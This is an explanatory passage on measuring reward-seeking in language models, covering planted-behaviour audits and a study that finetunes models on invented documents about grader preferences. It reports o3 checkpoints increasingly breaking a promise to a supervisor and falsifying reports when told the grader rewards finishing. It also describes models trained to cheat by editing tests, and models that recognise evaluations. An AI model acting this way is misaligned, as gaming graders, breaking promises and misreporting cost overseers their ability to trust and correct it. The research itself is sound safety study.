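Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow finetuning alters a small, readable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed slowly during ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* reports that results also vary a lot with how researchers trained the target, and treats it as unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

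Most of the 14 behaviours in the benchmark aren't obviously goals either. Flattery and growing steadily more cheerful are habits, and an auditor can identify a habit without showing that the model is trying to achieve anything. A few are closer to goals, such as secretly wanting users to become attached. Even in those cases, the target was playing a fictional model called PRISM-4 and had been told so in its system prompt.

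If a tool can't find a planted behaviour that left an obvious trace, it probably won't find a natural behaviour that left a fainter trace. But if it does find the planted behaviour, it may have detected only the trace of finetuning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured something close to a goal without reading activations. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. A grader is an automated process that scores the model's outputs, usually during training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that would lead the two kinds of model to behave differently.

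They finetuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure compares how often the two copies use comprehensions:

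gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the grader prefers loops)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preferences. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must approve of EU law, and used comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell whom it was trying to please. The later version described two parties with conflicting preferences, so its results could contradict the hypothesis.

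Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model could therefore look least reward-seeking when it knows it is being tested, so the method would be least reliable when the model does seek reward. Researchers can't rely on the model's written reasoning either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

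The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the model that OpenAI saved during o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. If the grader gap had grown only because later checkpoints learned the documents better, the other gaps should have grown too.

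The model also faced a choice with more at stake. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

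The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

### Checking the instrument on models with known aims

Before measuring o3, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other tests, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

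The researchers blame that model rather than the method. Collins's experimenters' regress is a reason to distrust this sort of move, but the researchers had other grounds for it. Separate checks had found that this model learned its role least well, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. From that starting point, the readings had moved towards the users, as they should have. The exception still makes the method's absolute readings less trustworthy than its comparisons between versions of a model.

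A better test used two models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied the models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

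They also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A negative result on a new model could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

### What behavioural and internal evidence share

Reward-seeking is not a goal in the full sense. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a certain kind of task, and their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The two might behave very differently once nobody is grading them.

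The definition also refers to the inside of the model, because a model counts as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and has beliefs about it. The method infers these from behaviour, and so it shares some assumptions with internal evidence:

| Assumption | Latents, probes and steering | Reward-seeking measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores features as directions | Most methods need it | Not needed |
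| The researchers' concepts match the model's own | Needed for labels and training examples | Needed for "grader", "user" and "developer" |
| An intervention changes only what it is meant to change | Needed for steering | Needed for finetuning on documents |
| Planted cases resemble natural ones | Needed when researchers validate tools on them | Needed for part of the validation |
| Someone interprets the output correctly | Often a language model writing labels | Less of a problem, since code style is easy to classify |

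The method doesn't depend on directions or on labels for latents, so its agreement with a probe would be stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and an SAE. The most worrying assumption that the method and the probe share is the one about concepts. If a model doesn't separate "what the grader rewards" from "what counts as a correct answer", documents about graders may change its beliefs about correctness, and a probe trained on texts about graders may detect thoughts about correctness.

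Some internal evidence also suggests that training can produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that linear probes on Claude Fable 5 distinguish tasks that are easy to cheat on from tasks that aren't, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. But these findings come from a different company's model, so they support the general claim more than they support the measurements of o3. Probing the same four o3 checkpoints would be a more direct check, especially if the people training the probes hadn't seen the invented documents or the behavioural results.
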